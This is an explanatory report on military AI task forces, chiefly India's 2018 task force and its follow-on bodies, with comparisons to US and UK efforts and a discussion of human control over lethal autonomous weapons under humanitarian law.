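# Military and national-security AI task forces: what they review, and who keeps control of lethal and nuclear decisions

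## What is a military AI task force, and why do ministries create one?

On 2 February 2018, India's Ministry of Defence ordered the creation of a task force to study what artificial intelligence (AI) would mean for the country's security. In the order, quoted in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, the ministry asked for a "multi-stakeholder" body with members from government, the armed services, industry, start-ups and universities.

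A military AI task force is a temporary body that a government or military command sets up to handle AI outside its usual offices. Between May and October 2026, the United States and Britain launched or announced four that bear on defence. The AI they deal with is mostly machine learning, in which software learns patterns from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, lists military uses in its *Frequently asked questions* that include autonomous weapons, aids to military decisions, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. No single branch of a defence ministry looks after all of these, which is part of why ministers create a special body.

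### Study, delivery and standing bodies

"Task force" covers two quite different jobs, and neither is the same as the permanent office that often follows.

A study task force examines a question set by a minister or head of government, whose terms of reference state what it must examine, for whom and by when. The members gather evidence and make recommendations. They buy no equipment and command no troops, so their recommendations take effect only if the recipient acts on them. India's 2018 body was of this kind. A current American example is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026 ("super intelligence" is the term he has ordered federal agencies to use for AI). The Director of National Intelligence leads it, and an under secretary from the US Defense Department sits on it. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, its members have 120 days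 to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's part in managing them. Its role goes beyond study, since Trump also put it in charge of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups.

A delivery task force has the staff and authority to produce software that soldiers use. Britain launched one, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (RAID), in June 2026. It answers directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, who heads the armed forces. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* lists exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls among RAID's powers. Its first jobs are to process intelligence data fast enough to support operational decisions and to bring AI into military planning. Knighton said he was determined that it would not be "just another piece of window dressing".

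Others are much smaller. *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) describes a 180-day pilot under two captains, who place technical experts inside operational units to work AI into live missions. In July 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and the United Arab Emirates announced Task Force Talon Synapse. Its purpose is to boost the development of military AI applications, according to *US Central Command, UAE to launch artifical intelligence task force* (Stassis, 2026).

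A task force is temporary, while a standing council or agency has regular members, a budget and continuing duties. India created two standing bodies a year after its task force began work. The Ministry of Defence's order of 8 February 2019, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force*, established a Defence AI Council (DAIC) to set direction and a Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) to run projects. Gowri (2025) still treats the two as the foundation of Indian defence AI. Ukraine's defence ministry is building a permanent centre called "A1", with British support, to turn battlefield data into forecasts of enemy action, autonomous systems and command tools, according to Censor.NET's *Defense Ministry launches Defense AI Center "A1"*.

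The American counterpart is the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. It oversees the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and supports command.

Permanent offices can still be unstable, though. In 2025 the Pentagon moved this office under its research and engineering branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes the disagreement that followed. Critics thought that ending the office's direct reporting line to the department's leaders signaled to the forces that AI was not a priority, while supporters expected AI to move faster from the laboratory to the battlefield. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after the office was renamed, its public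 leadership page listed only two officials, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. This lack of information matters because, once a task force has dissolved, the standing office is where a legislator or a soldier would go to ask who is responsible for a system.

### Why ministries want a temporary body

Defence ministries have laboratories, procurement departments and planning staffs, but they mostly lack the technology itself, because commercial companies make the leading AI models. In the UK government's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), Knighton said that Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, had been central to US campaign planning in Iran, where it helped identify targets faster. He also said that the armed forces must revise their assumptions about AI every six months, while military equipment takes many years to develop,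 test and manufacture. A task force can place company engineers alongside officers, or bypass purchasing rules that suit warships better than software. The same idea is central to the approach of the Pentagon's AI office, which promises in the CDAO's *Organization* to harness private-sector AI rapidly and adapt it.

AI is also dual-use, meaning the same technology serves civilian and military ends. The Indian ministry wrote in its founding order that AI could drive economic growth and provide military superiority, and that India's engineers were an advantage to draw on. The task force later repeated this argument almost word for word in its report, which Analytics India Magazine quoted. If the experts work in civilian industry and universities, a committee of only officers and civil servants will lack much of the knowledge it needs.

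A task force can also help the armed services coordinate their AI purchases. An army, a navy and an air force each have their own budget and suppliers, and if each buys AI alone, they can end up with systems that do not share data. India's 2019 order left each service to fund its own applications but required DAIPA to decide on common tools and standards, and DAIC to arrange data sharing. Someone above the services had to propose this arrangement, and a task force with members from all of them was well placed to do so.

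Politicians most readily cite rivalry as the reason. India's Ministry of Defence told parliament that its task force would also study how other leading countries develop and use AI. Knighton argued that the side that adopts technology faster will win. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said "Speed wins; speed dominates", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 also contained its first dedicated line for autonomy and AI systems, at $13.4 billion, according to the news site MeriTalk.

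Rivalry is a weaker reason than it looks, because every government can cite it and each country's haste gives others a reason to hurry. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that military AI could make forces more lethal, shift the balance between attack and defence and strengthen non-state armed groups, and so add to instability unless governments manage it carefully. He recommends responsible adoption rather than abstention, together with efforts to make the competition itself less dangerous, which is harder than adopting AI quickly.

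### From sensor to strike

Much of what these bodies bring into service is decision-support software, which sorts information or proposes options while a person makes the decision. Such a system might sift satellite images, electronic signals and battlefield reports, then suggest a course of action to a commander. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

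The ICRC and the Pentagon define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words, but states have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Neither definition mentions AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts landmines as autonomous weapons because a sensor sets them off and no person chooses the victim. It also counts some of the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. The Pentagon excludes mines from Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

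Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who or what selects its targets. In an attack, a person or machine must find an object, track it, identify it, select it as a target, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to it. In the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon remains "semi-autonomous" even if software does nearly all of this, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The operator may choose a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but choosing a type, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count.

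Militaries and diplomats usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person starts or approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. The Pentagon's glossary counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so a weapon may still be autonomous when an official statement promises that a human will supervise it.

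A hypothetical armed drone searches a valley for a mobile air-defence radar. Its cameras and software are the same in every version of the scenario.

- In the loop: the software marks a vehicle on the operator's screen. The operator studies the picture, selects the vehicle and approves the attack, and the missile then guides itself. If the operator does nothing, the vehicle survives.
- On the loop: the software selects the vehicle and begins the attack. The operator sees this and has, say, fifteen seconds to call it off. If the operator does nothing, the missile destroys the vehicle.
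- Out of the loop: the enemy has jammed the radio link. Before launch the operator chose the valley, the hours of the search and the type of target, and the drone attacks whatever matches. Nobody looks at the vehicle before the missile hits it.

Much of the appeal of the last arrangement is that a drone that needs no link can keep working when communications are jammed. The example also shows that an operator's actual control depends on more than the label. If one operator has to watch thirty drones, or has two seconds instead of fifteen, being on the loop comes close to being out of it. An operator in the loop may approve whatever the software marks because it was right the last ninety times. The ICRC names this over-reliance as a risk of decision-support systems in general, so it can arise even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

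### The rules that any attack must meet

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to all of these arrangements. The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The rule of precaution requires feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a safer moment or calling off an attack when the facts change.

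The radar in the valley is an easy case for distinction because it is military by nature, and software can match its shape and signals to a stored profile. A lorry is harder because it becomes a lawful target only through its use, such as carrying ammunition, and one lorry looks much like another. People are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders gains protection from attack at that moment, which may come after the software has made its match.

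If a school bus stops beside the radar, an operator in the loop can see it and wait, while an operator on the loop has fifteen seconds to notice it. An operator who launched the drone without a link had to consider that possibility beforehand. The ICRC therefore concludes that anyone who uses an autonomous weapon is legally required to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active. That is feasible only within tight limits on place, duration and type of target. Most current use stays within such limits. Militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually with no civilians nearby and almost always with a person supervising.

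The ICRC takes a side in this debate and campaigns for new binding rules. The US government has used the same law to argue the other side. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated identification and engagement can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. In the example of the radar and the bus, either side could be right, depending on whether the software can recognise a bus and what its designers programmed it to do next.

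### Promotion and restraint in one mandate

Governments often ask the same people to speed up work on AI and to review its risks. According to FII News' *Minister sets goals for Task Force* (2018), the goals of India's task force included a tactical deterrent in the region, a picture of future transformative weaponry and the mitigation of catastrophic risk. DAIC, which inherited similar duties, must guide the "speedy adoption" of AI and also review whether its use in defence is ethical and safe. The British government freed RAID from standard controls and, in the same announcement, promised strict assurance processes and an advisory group that includes experts in ethics. The Super Intelligence Force must report on risks to a president who, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), ranks outpacing China above addressing public concerns.

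There is a decent case for combining the two jobs, because the people who bring a system into service know where it fails, and outsiders may never see the test results. But the two jobs have different deadlines. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast it deploys its leading projects, and required reports at least monthly after that. Such progress is easy to count, but a decision to hold a weapon back does not add to it.

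## How did India's 2018 task force work, and what came of it?

The Department of Defence Production, the part of India's defence ministry that oversees state-owned arms makers, issued the order of 2 February 2018. Its top official later took charge of carrying out the task force's advice, and many of the results ministers have reported are projects at companies the department oversees.

The armed forces already had some AI research to build on. *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a written answer to parliament that March from India's Ministry of Defence, listed four projects, including software that managed and summarised intelligence reports. The commerce ministry had also appointed an AI committee in 2017 to look at economic growth. In *India Takes the First Step to Building an AI Vision*, Reddy (2018) found that committee's treatment of national security perfunctory. He was a member of the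 defence ministry's group and presumed that the committee had left the subject to it.

### Members and meetings

The task force was chaired by Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the head of Tata Sons, which is the holding company of a conglomerate that sells both software services and defence equipment. Choosing an industrialist fit the ministry's view that most AI work happens in private companies. It also put the head of a likely supplier in charge of the group advising the ministry on how to work with suppliers.

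FORCE and GKToday's *N Chandrasekaran Task force constituted to study AI application in military* between them give most of the membership:

- Government: the National Cyber Security Coordinator, Gulshan Rai, with representatives of the defence ministry, the Indian Space Research Organisation and the Atomic Energy Commission.
- Armed services: one or more representatives each from the army, navy and air force.
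- Industry: Chandrasekaran and the head of Bharat Electronics, a state-owned maker of military electronics.
- Universities and think tanks: the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, the Indian Institutes of Technology in Mumbai and Chennai, and Reddy, then an analyst at Carnegie India.

Neither outlet names a start-up, although the ministry had asked for them. FORCE counted 18 members including Chandrasekaran, while GKToday described a 17-member body that he headed. GKToday most likely left him out of its count.

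The task force first met on 10 February, eight days after the order, and again on 28 April, according to FII News. At the April meeting, the members discussed an approach they thought basic to most uses of AI, in which software learns from data what normal behaviour looks like and flags anything unusual for people to examine. For example, it could learn the usual routes of merchant ships and flag one that stops in an odd place. An analyst would then have to find out whether the crew was, say, repairing an engine or laying mines. This is decision support, but from the start the ministry's goals for the task force also included "intelligent, autonomous robotic systems".

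On 21 May the ministry held a day-long workshop to list possible uses of AI. According to Business Standard's *Use of AI in defence forces a key challenge*, the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told the task force she wanted to know what would "encourage yet regulate" AI in the forces. She also named a lack of supporting infrastructure as a main obstacle, and it was still one eight years later. Officers from the three services and the coast guard attended, with senior staff from nine state-owned defence companies and the Ordnance Factory Board, which made ammunition and weapons. *Defence sector to use AI/ML*, a summary of the government's press release, reports that they discussed uses relevant to their own needs. A list made this way will mostly contain improvements to equipment the services already operate and the factories already make.

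Chandrasekaran's group handed its final report to Sitharaman on 30 June 2018, nearly five months after the order that founded the group. That was quick for a study that covered six kinds of warfare. According to the website of Rajnath Singh, the present defence minister, defence secretary Ajay Kumar said in 2022 that the task force had submitted its recommendations within three months. Kumar may have been counting from a later start, since a minister told parliament that year that the ministry had set up the task force in March 2018.

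### What the ministry asked for, and what it has disclosed

When the task force delivered its report, the ministry said that Sitharaman was "to accept it and to implement its recommendations", as quoted in NDTV's *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018). The public knows the report's contents mainly from three official descriptions. Two are the 2018 press release and a statement that the junior defence minister, Subhash Bhamre, made to the lower house of parliament later that year, which NDTV reported. The fullest is a written reply to the upper house of 28 March 2022, reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. The table compares the terms of reference, as FII News printed them, with what these three documents disclose.

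| Term of reference | What the ministry has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Study AI in India, in general and for defence, and its use in the US, China, Japan, Germany and Russia | Confirmation that the Indian study took place, without its findings |
| Recommend how to make India a significant AI power in aviation, naval, land, cyber, nuclear and biological warfare | Confirmation that the recommendations exist, without detail on any of the six |
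| Cover offensive, defensive and counter-AI needs | Confirmation of the offensive and defensive parts |
| Recommend arrangements for AI safety within defence | No mention |
| Recommend policies and institutions to regulate and encourage AI | A council, a project agency and a data management office |
| Suggest how defence laboratories, service units and universities could focus more on AI | AI courses in all defence training centres |
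| Recommend ways to work with start-ups and commercial firms | A framework for working with industry, including rules on intellectual property |
| Recommend requests for information on dual-use AI for the next two years | No mention |
| Recommend strategies for working with start-ups in the US | No mention |
| Recommend the funding needed | Rs 1,000 crore a year for five years |

Counter-AI means defeating an opponent's AI or protecting one's own, for instance by painting a vehicle so that recognition software mistakes it for something else. In a request for information, a ministry asks companies what they could supply, before it decides what to buy. One crore is ten million, so Rs 1,000 crore is ten billion rupees, or about $120 million.

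The 2018 press release gives almost no detail of the task force's advice. It lists the subjects on which the task force "made recommendations", in almost the same words as the terms of reference, but leaves out the recommendations themselves. The 2022 reply is more informative, but it covers only organisation, data, training and money, and neither document covers what AI should do in a war.

This gap is widest for nuclear and biological uses. Secrecy could explain it, since no government would publish advice about its nuclear forces, but the task force may also have had little to offer. The Atomic Energy Commission had a representative, but it oversees nuclear research and power and does not command nuclear weapons. The published member lists include no medical or biological institution. India has also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling biological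 weapons, so any lawful advice on "offensive" needs had to exclude biology. That left defensive work such as detecting an outbreak early.

The task force probably did address safety, despite the silence on it, because the ministry's 2019 order includes a duty to review the safe and ethical use of AI.

One member, Reddy, gave his personal views in July, soon after the task force submitted its report. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), he warned that lethal autonomous weapons could breach international humanitarian law. He added that India could set them aside for now and still gain enough from other uses of AI to keep a technological edge over Pakistan and possibly counter China's advances.

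### The order of February 2019

Bhamre told parliament that the government was studying the report. Manoj Joshi, of the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, says the government took another year to accept it. However, the implementing order is dated 8 February 2019, just over seven months after the report, which is still longer than the study took.

India's Ministry of Defence gave DAIC, the council, a very senior membership. The defence minister chairs it. The members are the chiefs of the army, navy and air force, the defence secretary, the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO, the ministry's network of laboratories), the ministry's financial adviser, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the head of the Integrated Defence Staff, which serves the three services jointly. The secretary for defence production acts as member secretary, and the order adds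 unnamed "eminent representatives" of industry and academia. The council has seven duties:

1. To make AI part of defence strategy.
2. To give strategic direction to the changes that AI brings to defence.
3. To guide data sharing and settle problems with it.
4. To guide partnerships with industry.
5. To review recommendations about acquiring technology and start-ups.
6. To review whether the use of AI in defence is ethical, safe, secure and protective of privacy.
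7. To set policies, with other institutions and companies, that deter misuse of the technology.

The first five concern getting AI into service, and only the sixth has the council judge whether a use of AI is acceptable. The order sets out no procedure for that review. For example, it does not require projects to come before the council at any stage, or give the council power to stop one.

DAIPA, the project agency that does the detailed work, is a committee of officials from the services, the laboratories and the state-owned companies, with outside members from industry and academia. Its ten duties include choosing a common set of software tools, setting standards for how teams develop and deliver AI projects, ranking proposed uses, releasing money as projects reach milestones, writing rules on intellectual property, and checking that projects finish on time and within budget. It must also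 encourage the services to add AI to systems they already operate. Safety is not listed among the ten duties, though it might fall under "standards".

The secretary for defence production chairs DAIPA and, as member secretary, helps run the council that supervises it. The same official also heads the department responsible for the companies that do much of the work. This makes coordination easy, but the council gets much of its information from an official who has a strong incentive to report progress.

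The order also required every defence training centre to identify what AI teaching it needed and provide it. The services were to select suitable staff and sponsor them for diplomas, master's degrees and doctorates, and the ministry encouraged personnel to take internships and sabbaticals at leading AI companies. The order does not mention nuclear or biological uses, though the terms of reference had named both.

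### The money

The order created two streams of funding. Each of the three service headquarters had to set aside Rs 100 crore a year for its own AI applications, for five years. The ministry would give DAIPA another Rs 100 crore a year over the same period for projects, infrastructure, data preparation and training. The total is:

(3 × Rs 100 crore + Rs 100 crore) × 5 years = Rs 2,000 crore

This is about $240 million over five years, or $48 million a year. The task force had asked for Rs 1,000 crore a year, or Rs 5,000 crore in all, and the ministry granted 40 per cent of that. The order let DAIC adjust the amounts later.

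Later accounts mostly repeat the plan. *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology*, published in August 2022 by the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, puts the defence production department's share at Rs 100 crore a year, which matches the order. A May 2026 brief from the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS, 2026), an Indian defence think tank, gives the same annual figure but describes DAIC as the body that allocates it. Financial Express' *Is AI taking over modern warfare?*, from October 2026, again gives Rs 400 crore a year for the services and the ministry together. It also cites a 2024 analysis in which the ministry's Rs 100 crore covers the whole five years. That would make the total Rs 1,600 crore, but the order provides the sum "each year".

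These figures are all allocations, and the money may not have been spent. Neither of the ministry's 2022 replies to parliament on the subject included a spending figure. The five-year period ended around 2024, but writers still gave the annual sums as current in 2026, so either the ministry extended the funding or the writers were repeating old figures.

### Counting the results

By Joshi's account, the ministry drew up an AI roadmap for the state-owned defence companies in August 2019. The figures that ministers have most often given to parliament come from this roadmap. By 28 March 2022 it contained 61 projects, and the companies had completed 26 of them. By 1 August 2022 it contained 70, and they had completed 40.

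The companies finished 26 projects in about two and a half years, then 14 more in four months. The pace may have jumped because the projects had started together, but there was also a deadline. On 11 July 2022 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products at the ministry's first "AI in Defence" symposium, the lead story in DRDO's *Newspapers Clippings* (2022) for that month. India was celebrating 75 years of independence that summer, which may partly explain the number of products.

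The 75 products and the 40 completed projects are separate counts, though later writers sometimes confuse them. The 40 include only work by state-owned companies, while the 75 also came from the services, DRDO, private industry and start-ups. Ajay Kumar said at the launch that more than 100 further projects were in development. *The future in the present* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) credits more than 75 products to DRDO alone, and CENJOWS credits DAIPA with identifying and executing more than 75 projects.

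Mohd Asif, a research intern at the Indian policy institute IMPRI, later reported 106 identified projects and 40 finished products. He dated the figures only to "recent assessments". If they are right, the companies took on 36 more projects after August 2022 and finished no more. More likely, the total was updated and the number of completions was not. Either way, the public has had no clear progress report since 2022.

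"Completed" is also vague, because a company can complete a project by building a prototype that no unit ever receives. The Silent Sentry is one product that did reach soldiers. It is a 3D-printed robot that slides along a rail on a border fence, detects people and recognises faces. An operator can control it remotely, or it can patrol by itself within set limits. Bhattacharjya attributes it to the Indian Army, while CENJOWS credits a DRDO laboratory. A total number of projects, given without details, is hard to check when two informed sources disagree about who built a well-known product.

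The changes to organisation and training are better documented. By March 2022 the services had written data policies, appointed data management officers and set up an AI sub-committee and a joint working group. By August 2022 all of DRDO's system laboratories had formed AI groups, and a defence institute had trained more than 1,000 people in AI and machine learning. The air force had a new unit developing applications for campaign planning and other uses. The March reply reported no progress on the task force's proposals for larger data centres and a network of test beds.

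The order requires DAIC to meet twice a year, which would make about 15 meetings by the end of 2026, but it is hard to establish how many have taken place. In two replies in 2022, the ministry explained why DAIC exists and who chairs it, but gave no date or decision from any meeting. CENJOWS lists DAIC's achievements as setting up the AI framework and allocating money. Kumar said that the ministry had implemented the task force's recommendations through DAIC, so the council had evidently done some work by then. No public example has come to light of DAIC using its power to review the ethics of a project. The ministry has since produced a testing framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, but Gowri still argues that India needs comprehensive rules for AI in defence operations.

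### From a border conflict to a national AI layer

India's forces used AI on a large scale during Operation Sindoor, the four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. The army used 23 applications to handle data during the fighting, according to the Centre for Land Warfare Studies, an army think tank. The centre's list includes a system that sorted electronic intelligence to identify and rank threats, and tools for weather forecasting and predictive modelling. Another application, Trinetra, gave commanders a single picture of the battlefield.

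That October, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni explained to reporters how the targeting software worked, Financial Express reported. He said the army had fed it 26 years of historical data on Pakistani military movements. The software combined this record with live feeds to predict where a particular gun or missile unit would be, and people then took part in carrying out the strikes. Its predictions were 94 per cent accurate, he said, but that figure measures how well the software located equipment, not how often strikes hit their targets or whether civilians were nearby. This is a much more consequential use of the pattern-finding that the task force had discussed in April 2018, because a wrong location is far more serious when it leads to a missile strike than when it leads an analyst to look again.

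It is uncertain how much of this resulted from the 2018 report. CLAWS traces India's formal work on defence AI to the task force, which also pressed the services to build the data policies that such software depends on. But the army faces Pakistan and China, and would probably have wanted these tools even without the task force.

The Integrated Defence Staff, the services' joint headquarters, took a leading role in 2026 and in March produced an AI policy for all three services. According to the India.com article *Amid Iran war, what is Indian Armed Forces' roadmap*, the policy treats lethal autonomous weapons (including drone swarms), AI-powered cyberattacks and battlefield prediction as core capabilities. It also provides for a dedicated defence cloud, built with private companies, and joint research centres with universities. Bose, in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, praised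 the policy's breadth and its attention to human oversight and humanitarian law. But he found little on timelines, budgets or measures of success, which the 2019 order had at least attempted.

That autumn, the defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, set out a more specific plan for India to build its own AI layer for the armed forces, meaning shared models and computing power on which each service could run its applications. His reasons, according to Indian Defense News' *India To Build Indigenous Military AI Layer*, were that the data are too sensitive and the technology too critical to leave to foreign companies. The ministry would get computing power through the IndiaAI Mission, the government's civilian AI programme, and use private partners the programme had already selected. Singh did not rule out cooperation with friendly countries.

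On 27 October 2026 the Indian AI company Sarvam announced an agreement with the Integrated Defence Staff to do much of this work. Its separate Chanakya division will build applications for operations, training and decision support, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). The army, navy and air force will have access to the same foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs), including Sarvam 105B, so lessons from one service's projects can help the others.

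The agreement covers much the same work as DAIPA's 2019 duty to choose common tools. The three services waited more than seven years for a shared set of models, and the joint headquarters signed the agreement. Part of the delay is excusable, because the language models at the centre of the new plan barely existed in 2019 and tools chosen then would have needed replacing. But a permanent agency is supposed to handle this kind of change.

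### The argument over pace and funding

Critics say India identified the right problem early but then moved too slowly and spent too little. Bhattacharjya compared India's Rs 100 crore per service with estimates of at least $2–3 billion a year for China's military AI and about $13 billion for America's. The Chinese figure is some 40 to 60 times the whole Indian plan of $48 million a year, and the American figure is about 270 times the plan.

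The comparison is rough. The Indian figure covers only money reserved for AI, while DRDO's laboratories and weapons programmes that include AI have their own budgets. The American figure probably includes a good deal of autonomous hardware. But accounting differences seem unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the ministry's own task force had asked for two and a half times what it got.

Retired Lieutenant General Raj Shukla, whom Bhattacharjya interviewed, argued that India needs leading technologists, large language models, data centres, computing power and energy as well as more money. He pointed to Ukraine, where AI-supported command software has cut the time between finding a target and striking it to minutes. Asif adds that DRDO, private companies and research institutions work together poorly, and that India still relies on foreign military technology.

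Some of the criticism comes from inside the state. In January 2025, six years after the 2019 order, the defence ministry took part in a seminar on military AI, where Samir Kumar Sinha, its director-general for acquisition, said that Indian manufacturers were in the early stages of adding AI to military platforms. WebJosh summed up the ministry's own study of the subject in the headline of its report, *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India's aspirations and capabilities*. Parliament's defence committee was milder. In December 2025 it found that the forces' AI computing cloud was progressing effectively, but recommended that every technology programme keep to its delivery dates, according to ETV Bharat (2025). A few months later the committee asked for long-term military planning to keep pace with warfare that demands more automation and AI, according to the Lokmat Times.

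Major General VTS Varaich, who works on the army's information systems, rejected the point about money at a summit in February 2026, saying it was "not the question of budget". In his account, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Indian Army advances AI transformation for technological self-reliance*, the army has funds and a long-term plan, and aims to put working technology into service rather than chase every new development. Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, the army's director-general of information systems, gave Bhattacharjya a more detailed reason for the pace. Many of the army's records are still on paper or in separate systems that do not exchange data. The army has to convert them into structured digital form before software can forecast supplies or equipment failures across the whole force, and large-scale tools for this are still in development.

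Chhibber has a strong case on data. More money for models would achieve little if a tank's maintenance history is only on paper. But the 2018 task force had identified data management as a priority, and the 2019 order gave DAIPA money to clean and prepare data. If paper records are still holding the army back in 2026, that supports the critics who say progress has been too slow, whatever one thinks about the budget.

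### Who decides to strike

Senior officers have become more explicit about human command as AI tools have come closer to targeting. In October 2026 the Chief of Defence Staff, General NS Raja Subramani, said that no force could survive without AI but that "the decision has to be made by the commander", Financial Express reported. India's representative at the United Nations similarly argued in June that human accountability must stay central, according to NDTV.

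Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the army, went further in a February 2026 speech, calling for human control "not as a slogan but as law", according to The Indian Express' *India must institutionalise human control over AI systems for military use*. His proposed law would sort military functions into those where AI may assist, those where it may recommend and those where people must always decide. He also wanted the army to test AI as thoroughly as it tests weapons, because software trained on clear satellite images can fail on the confused pictures that a battlefield produces. And he worried that AI advice gives commanders a "moral buffer" when, for example, a system gives a 90 per cent probability that a target is correct and the strike turns out to be wrong.

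Most of the army's present tools do not come close to raising that problem. At the February summit it showed software that marks exams, warns of landslides, detects tired drivers and recognises faces. It also has Sama Drishti, which lets commanders query operational and intelligence data in ordinary language. But PWOnlyIAS's *Indian Army AI Roadmap 2026-27* includes Project Storm Drone, which uses AI-enabled drones with lethal or non-lethal payloads to clear buildings where satellite navigation does not work.

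Chhibber told Bhattacharjya that the army keeps people in the loop or on the loop and that commanders remain accountable. In the same answer, he said that work on "fully autonomous combat roles" was in progress. The two statements are compatible only if he was describing current practice and not committing the army to human control in the future. Bhattacharjya writes that the army might later use AI to make lethal decisions independently.

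The agreement with Sarvam leaves a similar gap. IANS lists target acquisition among the ministry's focus areas for military AI, with human oversight of "operational decisions". Suppose the software searches a border sector, finds forty vehicles and presents three of them to an officer as missile launchers. The officer decides whether to fire, but the software has already excluded the other thirty-seven vehicles from consideration. A law of the kind Shinghal proposed would have to specify whether that exclusion counts as assistance, a recommendation or a decision that a person must make.

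## How have other countries organised their reviews?

India's ministry did not publish most of its task force's advice. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the same year as India's task force, published its advice at length, so outsiders can follow its reasoning and compare some of it with later events. France also released a public version of its defence review. Most of the bodies that governments have created since then handle implementation and publish much less.

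### The American commission

Congress created the commission as an independent body in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The law, quoted in JURIST's *US commission recommends against banning AI military weapons* (2021), required it to consider how to advance AI "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs" of the United States. The commissioners also had to consider what military advances in AI would mean for the law of armed conflict and for escalation, according to The Cipher Brief. They delivered their report to Congress, so the defence secretary could not keep it private.

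NSCAI's *Final Report* lists 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. Other members included Andy Jassy, who founded Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, according to Information Age. The commission had about two years and a full-time staff, with extra people on loan from government departments. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari describes classified briefings and talks with hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government.

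NSCAI's review covered much more than weapons. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) has chapters on emerging threats, warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, technical staff, confidence in AI systems and democratic values. The commissioners also asked for AI-based cyber defences and wanted biosecurity to become a top-tier priority, according to HSToday. They wanted the Pentagon to have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) lists those foundations as shared digital infrastructure, a workforce with digital skills, and more flexible budgeting and oversight of purchases.

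On lethal decisions, the commissioners reached four judgments, set out in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*:

1. Armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully, provided that a human commander or operator authorises their use and that the weapons are properly designed and tested.
2. The Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure that American weapons meet this standard.
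3. There is little evidence that America's competitors have procedures as rigorous.
4. The commission does not support a global ban.

The condition about human authorisation is so loose that even the jammed drone in the earlier example would meet it, because an operator authorised the launch. Breaking Defense (2019) had already reported that the commissioners defended autonomous systems as ethical and essential in their interim report without using the phrase "human in the loop".

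The commissioners opposed a ban mainly because they expected rivals to sign it and then cheat. "Commitments from states such as Russia or China likely would be empty ones," they wrote in the draft, which Information Age quoted. They also thought nobody could yet verify a treaty on AI weapons, and recommended research on verification. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts their confidence with the view of many human-rights and arms-control groups, which do not trust fully autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war. East Asia Forum's *Human decisions still needed in artificial intelligence for war* (2021) urged President Biden to reject the advice and look for a new way to keep human judgement in war.

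The commission's judgment about Pentagon procedures has held up least well. Its argument against a ban depended partly on those procedures being good enough to make one unnecessary. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the framework for autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

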